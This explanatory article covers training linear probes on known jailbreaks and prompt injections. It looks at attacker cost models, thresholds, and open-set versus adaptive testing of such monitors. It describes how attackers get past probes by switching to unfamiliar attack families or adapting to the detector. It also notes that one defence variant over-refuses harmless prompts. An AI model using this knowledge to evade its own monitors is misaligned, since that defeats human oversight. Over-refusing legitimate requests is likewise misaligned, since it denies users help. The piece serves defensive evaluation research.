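# Training probes on known attacks: the attacker's cost and overfitting to attack signatures

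## What is an attack-trained probe?

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to estimate whether the text the model is processing has some property, such as being harmful. Developers use probes as monitors, so that when the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system can refuse the request or send it to a slower, more thorough check. An attack-trained probe is one whose training examples include known attacks on language models.

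The attacks that matter here are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in text that a model processes for its user, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against that user. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites a case in which a single crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an attacker without anyone clicking on anything. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) counts both jailbreaks and prompt injections as malicious input, along with undisguised harmful requests and attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions.

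### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. It does this by adding information from earlier tokens and the output of a small neural network to the previous layer's vector. Because each layer draws on earlier tokens, the activation at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt.

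A linear probe turns an activation into a single number:

s(x) = w·h(x) + b

Here h(x) is the activation vector for the input x, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The weights w define a direction, and the score measures how far h(x) lies along it. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability that x is harmful, p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x))), and chooses the w and b that minimize the average penalty over labelled examples. The penalty is −log p(x) for a harmful example and −log(1 − p(x)) for a benign one, so confident mistakes get large penalties. Training the probe does not change the language model.

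The designer chooses which layer the probe reads. Fomin reads the final layer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use a middle layer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) join the activations of all layers into one long vector.

A prompt also has many tokens, and the probe needs one score for all of them. The simplest options are to read only the last token or average the activations over every token. Averaging works badly on long inputs, since a 20-token passage in a 2,000-token document makes up only 1% of the mean. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoid this by scoring each token separately, keeping a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and taking the highest value that average reaches.

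Developers accept these limitations because probes require very little extra computation. The obvious alternative is a second language model that reads every conversation, but Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the running cost if the second model is about as capable as the one it guards. A smaller guard model still adds overhead. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the overhead of using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen inputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 25%, against an illustrative 0.1% for a probe (they kept the true figures confidential). A probe reuses activations that the main model has to compute anyway, so the only extra work is multiplying them by the probe's weights and summing the results. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter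 model takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. However, only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that rents a model through a text-only interface cannot add its own probe.

### Two training sets

The weights w depend entirely on the examples, and this is where attack-trained probes part ways with the simpler kind.

A probe trained on plain requests learns from benign requests and undisguised harmful ones. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, trained such a probe on 800 harmful and 800 benign prompts. The harmful prompts came from three public collections, and 200 of the benign ones were chosen because they look suspicious. The training set included none of the jailbreaks they later tested.

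An attack-trained probe is also trained on known jailbreaks or injections. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a training set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, of which half were attempts to elicit information about biological weapons and half were harmless. They altered these prompts with transformations such as jailbreak templates, ciphers and translation into other languages.

A schematic example shows what the additional examples contain. Suppose that a cookery assistant has orders to keep the house soup recipe secret.

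- Plain request: "Give me the soup recipe."
- Attack: [opening text] "Give me the soup recipe." [closing text]

The request contains what the attacker wants. The bracketed text is the wrapper, which serves only to get the request past the assistant's refusal. Someone who wants the stew recipe can keep the wrapper and change one word. An attack family is the set of prompts produced by applying one technique or template to many requests. Kramár and colleagues likewise treat jailbreaks as functions that take one string of text and return another. They applied a list of such functions to their plain harmful prompts and used the results for testing, not training.

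Because the probe is linear, its score on a wrapped request splits neatly in two. Write δ for the change that the wrapper makes to the activation. Then

s(wrapped) = s(plain) + w·δ

If the training set contains only plain requests, it doesn't constrain w·δ, so a wrapper may raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. If a family of jailbreaks is then added to the harmful examples, and its wrapper never appears around a harmless request, training can reduce its penalty by making w·δ large and positive, whatever the request inside. The wrapper is then an attack signature, which is a feature that one family's examples share but that isn't what makes the request harmful.

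An experiment by Tehabsim and colleagues shows how much a wrapper can change a detector's score. They ran 850 harmful requests through an existing detector called MTK, once bare and once with an attack suffix. Like a linear probe, MTK uses the model's activations, but it compares them with those of stored plain prompts. At a setting meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, and with Meta's Llama-3-8B as the guarded model, MTK caught 96.9% of the bare requests but only 0.7% of those with the suffix. With Mistral-7B, it caught over 99% of both. A wrapper that defeats a detector on one model can have little effect on another, so a result from a single model may not hold for others.

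Some attacks don't fit the description of a request plus a wrapper. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wrapper attacks, which leave the request intact inside a template, from re-writer attacks, which paraphrase or completely rewrite it, often using another language model. In a rewritten request, the harmful part can't be cleanly separated from the disguise.

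Prompt injections fit this picture even less well. "Send money to this account" is an ordinary instruction when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a stranger's email. Kale and Vishwanath therefore define an injection as text in a tool's output that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. A probe trained on plain harmful requests has little basis for detecting an injection, because the instruction need not be harmful in itself. The closest thing to a plain version of an injection is the attacker's instruction without its formatting, which Kale and Vishwanath use both as a test case and as extra training data.

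The choice of training set might also make little difference. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts some of a model's attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens). The defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when its only harmful training examples were plain harmful requests, and 96.58% when two attack families were added. This defence is not a probe, so the result is at most weak evidence about how probes would perform.

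### Thresholds and error rates

To turn the probe's score into a decision, the developer sets a threshold, and the system flags any input that scores above it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the probe flags at that threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

The usual procedure begins from the false positives. The developer decides on a tolerable FPR, written α, collects a set C of benign prompts, scores them all, and places the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores:

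τ = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x in C }

With 1,000 benign prompts and a budget of 1%, this means sorting the scores and setting the threshold just below the ten highest. The calculation uses no attack examples. With a budget of 0.1%, only one of the 1,000 scores would be above the threshold, so a strict budget needs a large benign sample.

The choice of benign sample also matters. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 curated instructions to set their linear probe's threshold at a 5% false positive rate (FPR), then ran the probe on real users' prompts. Across four models, it flagged between 12% and 20% of the benign ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that thresholds failed to carry over from one dataset to another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful. An FPR depends on the benign traffic used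 to measure it, and a figure from curated test prompts may be several times too low for real traffic.

Small differences in the false positive rate (FPR) matter because nearly all traffic is benign. If 1,000 of a million requests are attacks, a probe that catches 90% of attacks will catch 900, and each percentage point of FPR will add 9,990 false alarms.

| FPR | Attacks flagged | Benign requests flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
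|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

At an FPR of 1%, eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms. If the system refuses every flagged request, it turns away almost 10,000 people with legitimate requests. Sending flagged requests to a second check does less harm. Checking all 10,890 takes some three hours of computing at about a second per item, the order of magnitude Kale and Vishwanath give for a detector built on a language model. A probe that only passes suspicious inputs along can therefore use a looser threshold than one that blocks them.

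The table makes the probe look better than it is by holding the TPR at 90% throughout. In practice, a stricter threshold misses more attacks, possibly many more. On Llama-2-7B, the plain-request probe of Tehabsim and colleagues caught an average of 70.5% of the prompts in twelve jailbreak families at a 5% budget and 36.3% at a 1% budget.

Researchers often report the AUROC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. It is convenient for comparing probes because it needs no threshold, but it averages over all false-positive rates, including rates no operator would accept. The Llama-2 probe that caught 36.3% of attacks when false positives were limited to 1% had a mean AUROC of 0.950. An attack family's scores can also cluster just below the threshold, so that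 a slightly lower threshold catches many more of its attacks. MTK's detection of one family on Llama-2 went from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

For these reasons, the most useful figure is the TPR at a stated low FPR. David and Fomin (2026) report TPR at 1% FPR in *Prompted to Discriminate*, and they describe this as the strict setting at which deployed monitors run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use a stricter limit, calibrating to refusals on 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

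### Attackers, and the two claims

A detection rate also depends on how the attacker behaves. A static attacker submits attacks fixed in advance, such as published jailbreaks, and does not adapt them to the detector. A black-box adaptive attacker sees only what any user sees, such as whether the system answered or refused, and uses it to revise the attack. A white-box adaptive attacker knows the internals of both the model and the probe and can tune an attack directly against the probe's score.

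Most of the evidence on probes comes from static attackers. Tehabsim and colleagues use only published jailbreaks, and Kale and Vishwanath exclude adaptive attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues collected attack prompts from human testers who were attacking other models and had no access to the probes. Kramár and colleagues, who deployed their probes, say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

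There are two claims to test about adding known attacks to the training set. The cost claim is that an attacker then needs more queries, time or money to get the same result. The signature claim is that the probe mostly learns to recognise the wrappers in its training data, which the next attack will lack.

A probe could overfit to attack signatures and still make attacks harder. Even if it recognises only old wrappers, it stops everyone who copies a published jailbreak, and finding a new wrapper takes some effort. The probe's value depends on how much effort that is, and on whether the attacker has to repeat it for each request or only make it once for a whole family of requests.

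Probes trained on plain requests, without attack examples, also learn signatures. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on collections of harmful and ordinary questions and got above 98% accuracy on held-out questions from the same collections. They traced much of that success to the phrasing of the questions and to trigger words, so a question about how to "kill" a computer process could be flagged as harmful. An attack-trained probe has to show an advantage over these imperfect probes.

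## What counts as raising the attacker's cost?

A successful jailbreak has several kinds of cost for the attacker, and a probe can raise one without changing the others.

The easiest part of the attacker's cost to measure is what the provider charges for the tokens sent and received in one attempt. Most attempts fail, so the attacker has to pay for a series of them until one works. This search also takes a skilled person's time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that testers jailbroke every system, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

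A provider that notices repeated flags can also close the attacker's account. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes a race in which the attacker tries several models and either finds a weak one, gives up, or attracts the attention of security staff. It does not estimate the cost to the attacker of being noticed.

Finally, an attack that gets past the safeguards may produce a worse answer, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's announcement, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) cite early evidence for this tax and later evidence that it disappears as models become more capable. They did not check the accuracy of the answers they obtained. A probe could also make answers worse if a request vague enough to escape it gets a vaguer answer. If only half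 the answers are usable, the attacker needs twice as many and may not be able to tell which half to trust.

### One answer or many

Some jailbreaks work for a single request, and others work for almost any request in a subject area. FAR.AI calls the second kind universal. The difference matters because an attacker pays for the search once and can then spread the cost over every later use. If the search costs S, the attacker wants n answers, each attempt costs c, and an attempt with the finished jailbreak succeeds with chance r, then

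cost per answer = S/n + c/r

Suppose the search costs $300, an attempt costs 10 cents and r is 0.75. One answer then costs a little over $300, but a thousand answers cost about 43 cents each.

A probe that catches a wrapper almost every time drives r towards zero, so the attacker has to spend S again to find a new one. This is less of a burden if the next wrapper yields many answers before the provider adds it to the training set.

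The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes a similar distinction in a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scheme scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately, each from zero to three. It also scores scope, from zero for a jailbreak that works for one specific action to three for one that works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.

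### Cost per success

An attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals that an attacker reaches, doesn't show how much the attacker spent. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine the two. TRACE is a defence that trains a language model to reason about the whole conversation before each reply. To evaluate it, they define

cost per success = mean budget / ASR

The mean budget is the attacker's average spending per goal, including goals the attacker never reaches. For N goals, total spending is N times the mean budget and the number of successes is N times the attack success rate (ASR), so the cost per success is the mean budget divided by the ASR. The Defense Robustness Index is the cost per success with the defence divided by the cost per success without it. An index of 1 means the defence adds nothing to the attacker's cost per success.

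Their test with an automated single-turn attack shows why both quantities are needed. Against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, the attack used an average of 3.5 attempts per goal and reached 90.8% of its goals within ten attempts. With TRACE, it used 8.0 attempts and reached 38.3%. Dividing average attempts by success rate shows that attempts per success rose from 3.9 to 20.9, a factor of 5.4. Average attempts per goal rose only 2.3-fold because the attack stopped after ten attempts on any goal it hadn't reached.

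The index becomes unstable when successes are rare. TRACE's highest value, 122, comes from an attack that succeeded on two of 120 goals (1.7%). An earlier training stage of the same defence let through three goals and scored 83.

The units also differ between attacks. Miah and colleagues count conversation turns for some attacks, separate attempts for others and search iterations for the rest. The unit cancels in comparisons within one attack, but there is no way to tell which attack takes the least effort. They also tested NBF, a learned filter that scores a numerical representation of the conversation. NBF multiplied the effort needed for one attack by 31.3 and for another by 1.1. An attacker would presumably choose the second, unless it took far more effort to begin with, which the index can't show.

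A defence can also score well by refusing too much. One variant of TRACE, trained with a simpler reward and without harmless examples on sensitive topics, cut the success rate of one attack to 0.8%, compared with 20.8% for the full version. But it also refused 36.7% of the harmless prompts in an over-refusal test, compared with 7.0% for the full version. A cost ratio therefore means little unless both defences have the same false-positive rate. To test whether attack-trained probes raise the attacker's cost, the cost against such a probe should be divided by the cost against a probe trained on plain requests, with both thresholds set to flag the same share of benign traffic.

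Many evaluations report only the success rate within a fixed number of attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives such figures for prompt injections from Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 645 attacks per success on Argon and about 6 on Nemotron. The success rates differ by a factor of 41, but the implied numbers of attacks differ by a factor of about 110. The assumption is crude because some attacks are much better than others, but the calculation shows how success rates can understate a difference in the attacker's cost.

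### A dollar price for a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated the search cost in dollars. They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that combines them into complete attacks, which they call candidates. Their test requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A candidate counts as a universal jailbreak for a model if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain.

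Their appendix models an attacker who tries the candidates in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The estimate below is for one model and one domain.

1. Take the average price of an attempt, c, from the tokens used and the provider's prices.
2. Screen each candidate on 8 requests and drop it unless at least 4 succeed. A candidate's measured success rate gives its chance of surviving, s.
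3. Run the survivors on more requests, up to 103 in total, and accept a candidate if at least 75% succeed. Call the chance of passing q. The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size: it is meant to give an 80% chance of accepting a candidate whose true success rate is 85%, and a 5% chance of accepting one at 75%. Before computing q, they mark down success rates below 90% and treat anything at or below 50% as zero.
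4. Work out the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate uses 8 attempts and survivors use another 95, so the average is 8 + 95s̄, where s̄ is the average chance of surviving the screen.
5. Work out how many candidates the attacker has to try. This is the size of the pool, N, divided by the sum of s × q over all candidates.
6. Multiply by a redundancy factor, R, which is 1 if the successful candidates use entirely different techniques and larger if they overlap. Ten variations on one idea are harder to hit upon by chance than ten separate ideas.

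The expected cost is then

cost = c × (8 + 95s̄) × N / Σ(s × q) × R

In an example with invented numbers, an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates survive the screen, the sum is 20 in a pool of 1,000, and R is 1.5. The attacker tries 50 candidates at 12.75 attempts each, which costs about $96 after the redundancy correction.

If no candidate is universal, the sum is close to zero and the formula gives an unbounded cost. Timm and colleagues then replace the sum with 3.0, because a search that finds nothing is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about three expected successes. This gives a lower bound of about $14,200. The bound depends on how far they searched, so a larger search that still found nothing would raise it.

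| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (1,000 candidates) | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance (500 candidates) | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search | Modelled cost of finding one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206; biological above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581; biological above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 in all five |
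| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 in all five |

The widely quoted figures of $58 and $278 are simple averages rather than six-step estimates. Each is the total spending on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies totals of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak gets little from dozens of near-copies, so the six-step estimate better reflects what that attacker would pay. FAR.AI announced a figure of $24 for Grok's cyber domain and called it the model's weakest, but the six-step estimate for the same domain is $206, the highest of the four domains in which the search succeeded.

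The modelled cost also depends on how sensibly the attacker behaves. Without the 8-request screen, the cost for Grok rises to between $719 and $954. Timm and colleagues found that varying this and other settings changed the dollar amounts but not the ranking of the models, so they describe the figures as a relative comparison of difficulty for anyone who lacks their software.

Expert guidance helped more than comparing the raw counts would indicate, because the expert pool was half the size of the random one. On Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one domain, against 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. At those rates, an attacker would need to try about two expert candidates to find a universal jailbreak on Gemini, or about 56 random ones. A single experienced tester chose the expert combinations without tuning them to any particular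 model. Neither pool produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

These prices exclude the expert's time. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the seven hours Davies reports for some models would cost $700, more than the modelled query bill in any domain where the search succeeded. A probe that doubles the number of queries may therefore matter less to a skilled attacker than one that adds a day of work.

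A larger gap for this question is that the study excludes adaptive attacks, which iterate against the target. Timm and colleagues left these out because they are expensive, and note that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The $14,200 bound therefore does not cover an attacker who adapts. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives some idea of what a static test can miss. When Cisco's testers could build on earlier replies in a conversation, their success rate rose from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, and from low single digits to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4. It fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models, so a static test does not always overstate the strength of a defence.

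Grading errors also make the estimates somewhat uncertain. In a check against human labels, the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the true costs are probably a little lower than the published ones. The study also tested each company's safeguards as a whole, so readers can't tell from the prices how much of the protection came from a probe, or whether a model had one.

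### The cheapest remaining route

A simple calculation shows how a probe can greatly raise the cost of one attack family and still do little to the attacker. Suppose that an attempt from family f gets a harmful answer from the model with chance p, and that the probe flags and blocks the attempt with chance d. An attempt then succeeds with chance p(1 − d), and the expected number of attempts is

1 / (p(1 − d))

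The following numbers are arithmetic on invented values, not measurements.

| Family | p | Attempts without the probe | d | Attempts with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the probe | 0.20 | 5 | 0.90 | 50 |
| Unfamiliar to the probe | 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.10 | 7.4 |

When tested only on the known family, the probe multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by ten. But an attacker who has both families will switch to the unfamiliar one, so the probe raises the number of attempts only from 5 to 7.4, or about 50%. The attacker's cost depends on the easiest remaining route. Raising d for the known family from 0.90 to 0.99 would therefore not increase the number of attempts this attacker needs.

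Switching has an upfront cost if the attacker first has to find the unfamiliar family. Switching saves 42.6 attempts per answer, or $4.26 at 10 cents an attempt. If finding the new family costs $58, the savings cover that cost after 14 answers. An attacker who wants only one answer is better off staying with the known family and paying $5. The same probe can therefore keep a casual attacker on the route that costs more per answer while barely affecting one who wants hundreds of answers.

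The attacker can also switch to another model, where the probe has no effect, or get the same help elsewhere. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to take a website offline. Black-market services already sell attacks that do this, so a jailbreak that does no better than those services would score zero for capability gain under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme.

Losing accounts may deter an attacker more than the price of the queries. In the example, each success with the known family takes 50 attempts, which produce about 45 flags. If the provider closes an account after three flags, the attacker loses about 15 accounts per success. The unfamiliar family produces fewer than one flag per success. The rule would also close some ordinary users' accounts, since at a false-positive rate of 1%, 300 harmless requests produce three flags on average.

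The formula assumes that attempts are independent of one another and that, within each attempt, the probe's result is independent of whether the model complies, but both assumptions can be wrong.

A probe that reads only the prompt gives the same prompt the same score each time, so d is the share of a family's variants that the probe catches, and an attacker who finds an uncaught variant can keep using it. With d = 0.90, finding one takes about ten tries if the attacker can tell a flag from an ordinary refusal. If the variant also works for other requests, each later answer takes five attempts, as it did without the probe. A hundred answers would then take about 510 attempts, rather than the 5,000 the formula gives. Feedback can also change d, which falls if the attacker learns from each refusal and rises if the provider retrains the probe on what it has caught.

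The second assumption may be the weaker one. The probe reads the model's own internal state, so a disguise that leads the model to answer may also hide the request from the probe. In the example, 20% of attempts from the known family succeed against the model and the probe misses 10%. If the two are independent, 2% of attempts do both, which gives the 50 attempts above. But if the model answers every attempt that the probe misses, 10% do both, and the attacker needs only 10 attempts. If the probe catches every attempt that the model would have answered, the family is useless to the attacker. The true-positive rate is 90% in all three cases. To tell them apart, a tester has to measure how often the probe flags the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

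## What can an open-set test show, and what needs an adaptive one?

Researchers test attack detectors in four main ways, which differ in how closely the test attacks resemble the training attacks. The same detector can catch over 99% of attacks in one test and about 25% in another.

### Four tests

The easiest test uses a random split. The tester pools and shuffles all the labelled examples, trains the detector on most of them and tests it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this, often five times, so that every example is tested once. Each attack family and each source collection then appears in both the training and test data. A good result therefore supports only the claim that the detector recognises new examples of attack families it was trained on.

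Duplicate examples can inflate even that result. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) removed 18% of a public collection of network traffic as exact duplicates before splitting it. Zaro's detectors look for attacks in records of network connections, not in prompts, but the study is useful here because it tests the same detectors on a random split, on unseen attack families and against an attack that adapts to the detector.

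Leave-one-dataset-out testing is harder. Public prompts come in collections, each with its own format, topics and style. The tester trains the detector on all the collections but one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this until every collection has had its turn. For collection i out of K,

result(i) = performance on collection i of a detector trained on the other K − 1

A good result shows that the detector doesn't depend on the quirks of one collection. The AUROC of Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 on a random split to 0.912 in the open-set test. Eleven of the 17 collections in that benchmark contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so a single round gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate but no AUROC. Fomin therefore pools the scores from all rounds, which makes the AUROC harder to interpret because it compares scores from separately trained probes.

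The missing collection may also use the same techniques as the others, so leaving it out is not yet an open-set test. For an open-set test, the tester leaves out a whole attack family. In Zaro's version, the tester removes every example of the family, retrains the detector on benign traffic and the remaining families, sets the threshold on benign examples, and measures the true-positive rate (TPR) on the missing family. Repeating this for each family takes a few extra training runs. A good result supports the claim that the detector catches, on average, techniques it has never seen.

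In an adaptive test, the tester freezes the detector and its threshold. Before attacking, the tester must state what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what budgets the attacker has. The tester then plays the attacker, adapting the attack to the detector, and records the lowest detection rate the attack reaches at each budget. The result applies to an attacker with that knowledge, freedom and budget.

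### Open sets and closed worlds

The term "open set" comes from computer vision. In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, observed that almost all recognition experiments used closed sets, in which the training data include every class that appears in the test. They proposed a measure of how far a problem departs from this:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes) )

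The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. If a system trains on ten classes, has to identify those ten, and is tested on 30, openness is 1 − √(20/40), or about 29%. A closed problem has an openness of zero. Nobody can calculate openness for attacks on language models, because the testing classes include techniques that no one has invented yet.

Their diagnosis applies directly to linear probes. A linear classifier divides the input space in two and labels everything on each side, however far it lies from any training example. In their illustration, a classifier that has learned to separate dogs from birds and frogs labels a raccoon as a dog. A linear probe likewise labels every input "harmful" or "benign" and has no label for unfamiliar inputs.

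This remedy is harder to apply to attack probes. In their formal definition, the unknown classes are all negatives (a raccoon is not a dog), so a classifier can reject whatever looks unfamiliar. But an unseen attack family belongs to the positive class, so a probe that flagged only inputs that look like known attacks would miss it.

Network security researchers encountered this problem earlier. Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) criticised intrusion detection for borrowing a closed-world assumption, that the available examples cover everything the system will encounter. Machine learning is good at finding more of what it has already seen, but an intrusion detector is most useful for catching attacks it hasn't seen. Zaro cites the paper as an early explanation of why machine learning struggles to find novel attacks in network traffic.

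### Average and minimum

Let D(a) be the chance that a detector with a fixed threshold flags an attack of type a. An open-set test takes n families, chosen without regard to the detector, and uses them to estimate average detection over the population they came from:

average ≈ ( D(f₁) + D(f₂) + … + D(fₙ) ) / n

An adaptive test looks for the lowest detection that the attacker can reach:

minimum(B) = min { D(a) : a in A(B) }

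Here A(B) is the set of attacks that the attacker can construct with budget B and that still work on the model.

A probe can have a high average detection rate across attack families and still miss one family entirely. If it catches eleven of twelve tested families every time and the twelfth never, its average is about 92%. The average gives no lower bound on the detection rate for families outside the test.

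The detector MTK comes close to this pattern. On Llama-3, at a setting meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, it caught an average of 74.2% across the twelve jailbreak families of Tehabsim and colleagues, but only 0.2% of the family it detected least often. MTK would therefore catch about three in four attempts by an attacker who picked families at random, and almost none by one who had found the worst family. The second attacker would not need to adapt anything, because that family was already public. The lowest detection rate in an open-set test is an upper limit on the detector's worst-case rate against anyone who can copy the attack. Such a test can refute a claim of robustness but can't establish one.

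A detector can perform even worse when the attacker knows about it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a linear probe that separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 but blocked none of the prompts from an attack that took the probe into account.

The average also depends on how the tester weights the families. Zaro tested XGBoost, a detector built from many small decision trees, at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. It caught 40.2% of attacks from left-out families with each family weighted equally, and 70.0% with each weighted by its number of test connections. Neither weighting is correct, since real attackers will favour the families that work.

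Zaro found a minimum above the average, contrary to the earlier results and to what one would expect. The study's adaptive attacks altered connections from known attack families, within a budget that limited how much each measured feature could change. At the largest budget in the main comparison, 0.2, a typical feature could change by a factor of about 1.9. All figures below are at an FPR of 1%, averaged over five random draws of the training data.

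| Detector | Known families, random split | Lowest detection under adaptive attack | Average over six left-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (decision trees) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN (neural network) | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

Zaro had planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, and added the left-out families only as a sanity check. The check showed that altered attacks were a poor substitute. For every detector and every draw of the training data, the detection rate for altered attacks was higher than the average rate for the left-out families, by 24 to 72 percentage points on average. The two tree-based detectors withstood the altered attacks equally well, but one caught almost twice as many attacks from new families as the other.

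The definitions above explain the reversal. The minimum is guaranteed to be no higher than the average only if A(B) contains the families being averaged. Zaro's A(B) contained small changes to known attacks, but not the left-out families. An adaptive test of a probe has the same limitation if the attacker may only edit known jailbreaks. If the attacker may write any prompt, A(B) also includes undiscovered families, but it is too large for any search to cover much of it.

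### Few families, and related ones

An open-set test with thousands of prompts may still contain very few families. Suppose that a detector misses a family if it catches less than half of its attacks, and that q is the share of all families that it misses. If the tester draws n families independently, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that leaves this chance at 5% is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

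For n = 12, this gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. A detector that passes on all twelve families could still miss that share of all existing families, at 95% confidence. At that miss rate, an attacker who tried new families at random would need between four and five, on average, to find one the detector misses. The limit falls slowly as the tester adds families, and getting it down to 5% takes 59 families with no misses.

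*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that AdvGuard, a detector for prompts that try to extract a system's hidden instructions, caught 99.98% of attacks from left-out families with no false positives. But the test covered only four families, and by the formula, four successes out of four are compatible with missing 53% of families. Although each round used about 2,000 test examples, half of them benign, a thousand prompts from one family reduce the uncertainty only about that family. Tehabsim and colleagues make the same reservation about their own error bars, which account for the choice of prompts within the twelve families but not for the existence of other strategies.

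The formula also assumes independent draws, but published attack families are often related. Three of the twelve families in that study use the same paraphrasing technique with three different language models, and two others both use a language model to refine a prompt. Counting each group as one family leaves nine families and raises the 22% to 28%.

A left-out attack family can look easier to detect than it is if a similar family stays in the training data. All four of Zaro's detectors caught every distributed denial-of-service attack (one that floods a server from many machines) without having trained on any. Zaro attributes this to their resemblance to the ordinary denial-of-service attacks that remained in training. Excluding this family from the average lowers the FT-Transformer's detection rate on left-out families from 22.8% to 7.4%. The neural networks did much worse in the reverse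 case, catching only about 4% of ordinary denial-of-service attacks after training on the distributed kind.

Fomin measured the same leak between collections of prompts. Two of the collections consist of plain harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of the requests in a collection when only that one was left out of training, and 44.6% when both were. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in external text, leaving out the whole category instead of one collection lowered accuracy by a percentage point or less. A tester can't tell in advance which related collections matter, so it is safer to leave them all out together.

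Results for a single family can also depend on chance. Zaro's FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of a left-out family of botnet traffic after one random draw of the training data and none of it after the other four. On Mistral, MTK's detection of one jailbreak family ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which stored prompts it used for comparison. A per-family figure from a single training run may therefore reflect the random draw more than the detector's ability to catch that family.

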